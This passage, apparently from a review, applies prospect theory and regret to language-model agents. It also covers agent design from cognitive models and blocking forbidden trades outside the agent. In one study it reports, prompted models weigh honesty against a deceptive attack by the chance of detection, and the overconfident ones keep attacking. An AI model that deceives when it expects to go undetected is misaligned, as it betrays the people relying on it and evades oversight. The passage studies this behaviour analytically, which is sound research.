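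In a second game, honesty earned 10 points, while a deceptive attack earned 100 points if it went undetected and lost 100 if it was detected. The two choices have the same expected value when the chance of detection is 45%. Language models prompted to be overconfident kept attacking even when detection was almost certain, and those prompted to be pessimistic hardly ever attacked, even when detection was impossible. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the agent's built-in beliefs than on the real risk. But the prompts supplied those beliefs, so the language models may just have followed their instructions.

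To use this definition of safety, a developer would need to know which beliefs a system cannot form. The theory assumes this is known, but for a real language model someone would have to find out, and the answer might change with a different prompt.

### From what a system does to what it should do

An objection to all these uses is that a descriptive fit does not establish what a system should do. If a model perfectly predicts the choices of a reckless trading agent and the developer adopts that model as the specification, the agent will meet the specification despite being reckless.

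The same parameters can still measure departures from a norm once someone has chosen one. In prospect theory, an agent that maximises expected value has σ, λ and γ equal to 1 and a very large β. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Ian Foster, 2026) lists regret among the ways to judge an agent's behaviour. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's own. In the earlier choice between a sure £5 and a 50% chance of £12, the gamble's expected value is £1 higher, so the average regret in pounds equals the probability of taking the sure option.

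| σ | β | Chooses the gamble | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | £0.27 |
| 1 | 5 | 99% | £0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38% | £0.62 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7% | £0.93 |

The fitted parameters show where the regret comes from. At σ = 1, all of it comes from inconsistency, and raising β almost removes it. At σ = 0.5, the agent values the options differently from the norm, and greater consistency increases the regret. A developer who knew only that the agent often took the sure £5 couldn't tell which problem to fix. But this diagnosis works only if the data can identify the parameters, and estimates of λ in particular are often too unstable for that.

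Whether a choice counts as correct can also depend on the norm. Suppose an agent invests for a client whose loss-aversion parameter is λ = 2, and it can accept a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £6. The toss has an expected value of £2, so an agent that maximises expected value accepts. With linear value and undistorted probabilities, the toss is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the client, who would refuse it. The client's own fitted parameters would be a better norm here than expected value.

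*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes another prescriptive use, in which developers build agents around the steps of a cognitive model. For example, an agent can choose its words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them, much as in the politeness model. Because the cognitive model serves as a design, it doesn't have to describe the language model's existing behaviour. But the finished agent still needs testing, because the language model may not carry out each step as the developer intended.

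For actions that must never happen, even a low measured violation rate may be too high. Foster recommends enforcing such limits outside the part of the system that makes decisions. For example, a fitted model might predict that a trading agent will almost never place a trade above £1,000, but a separate program that blocks larger trades would enforce the limit even if the prediction were wrong.
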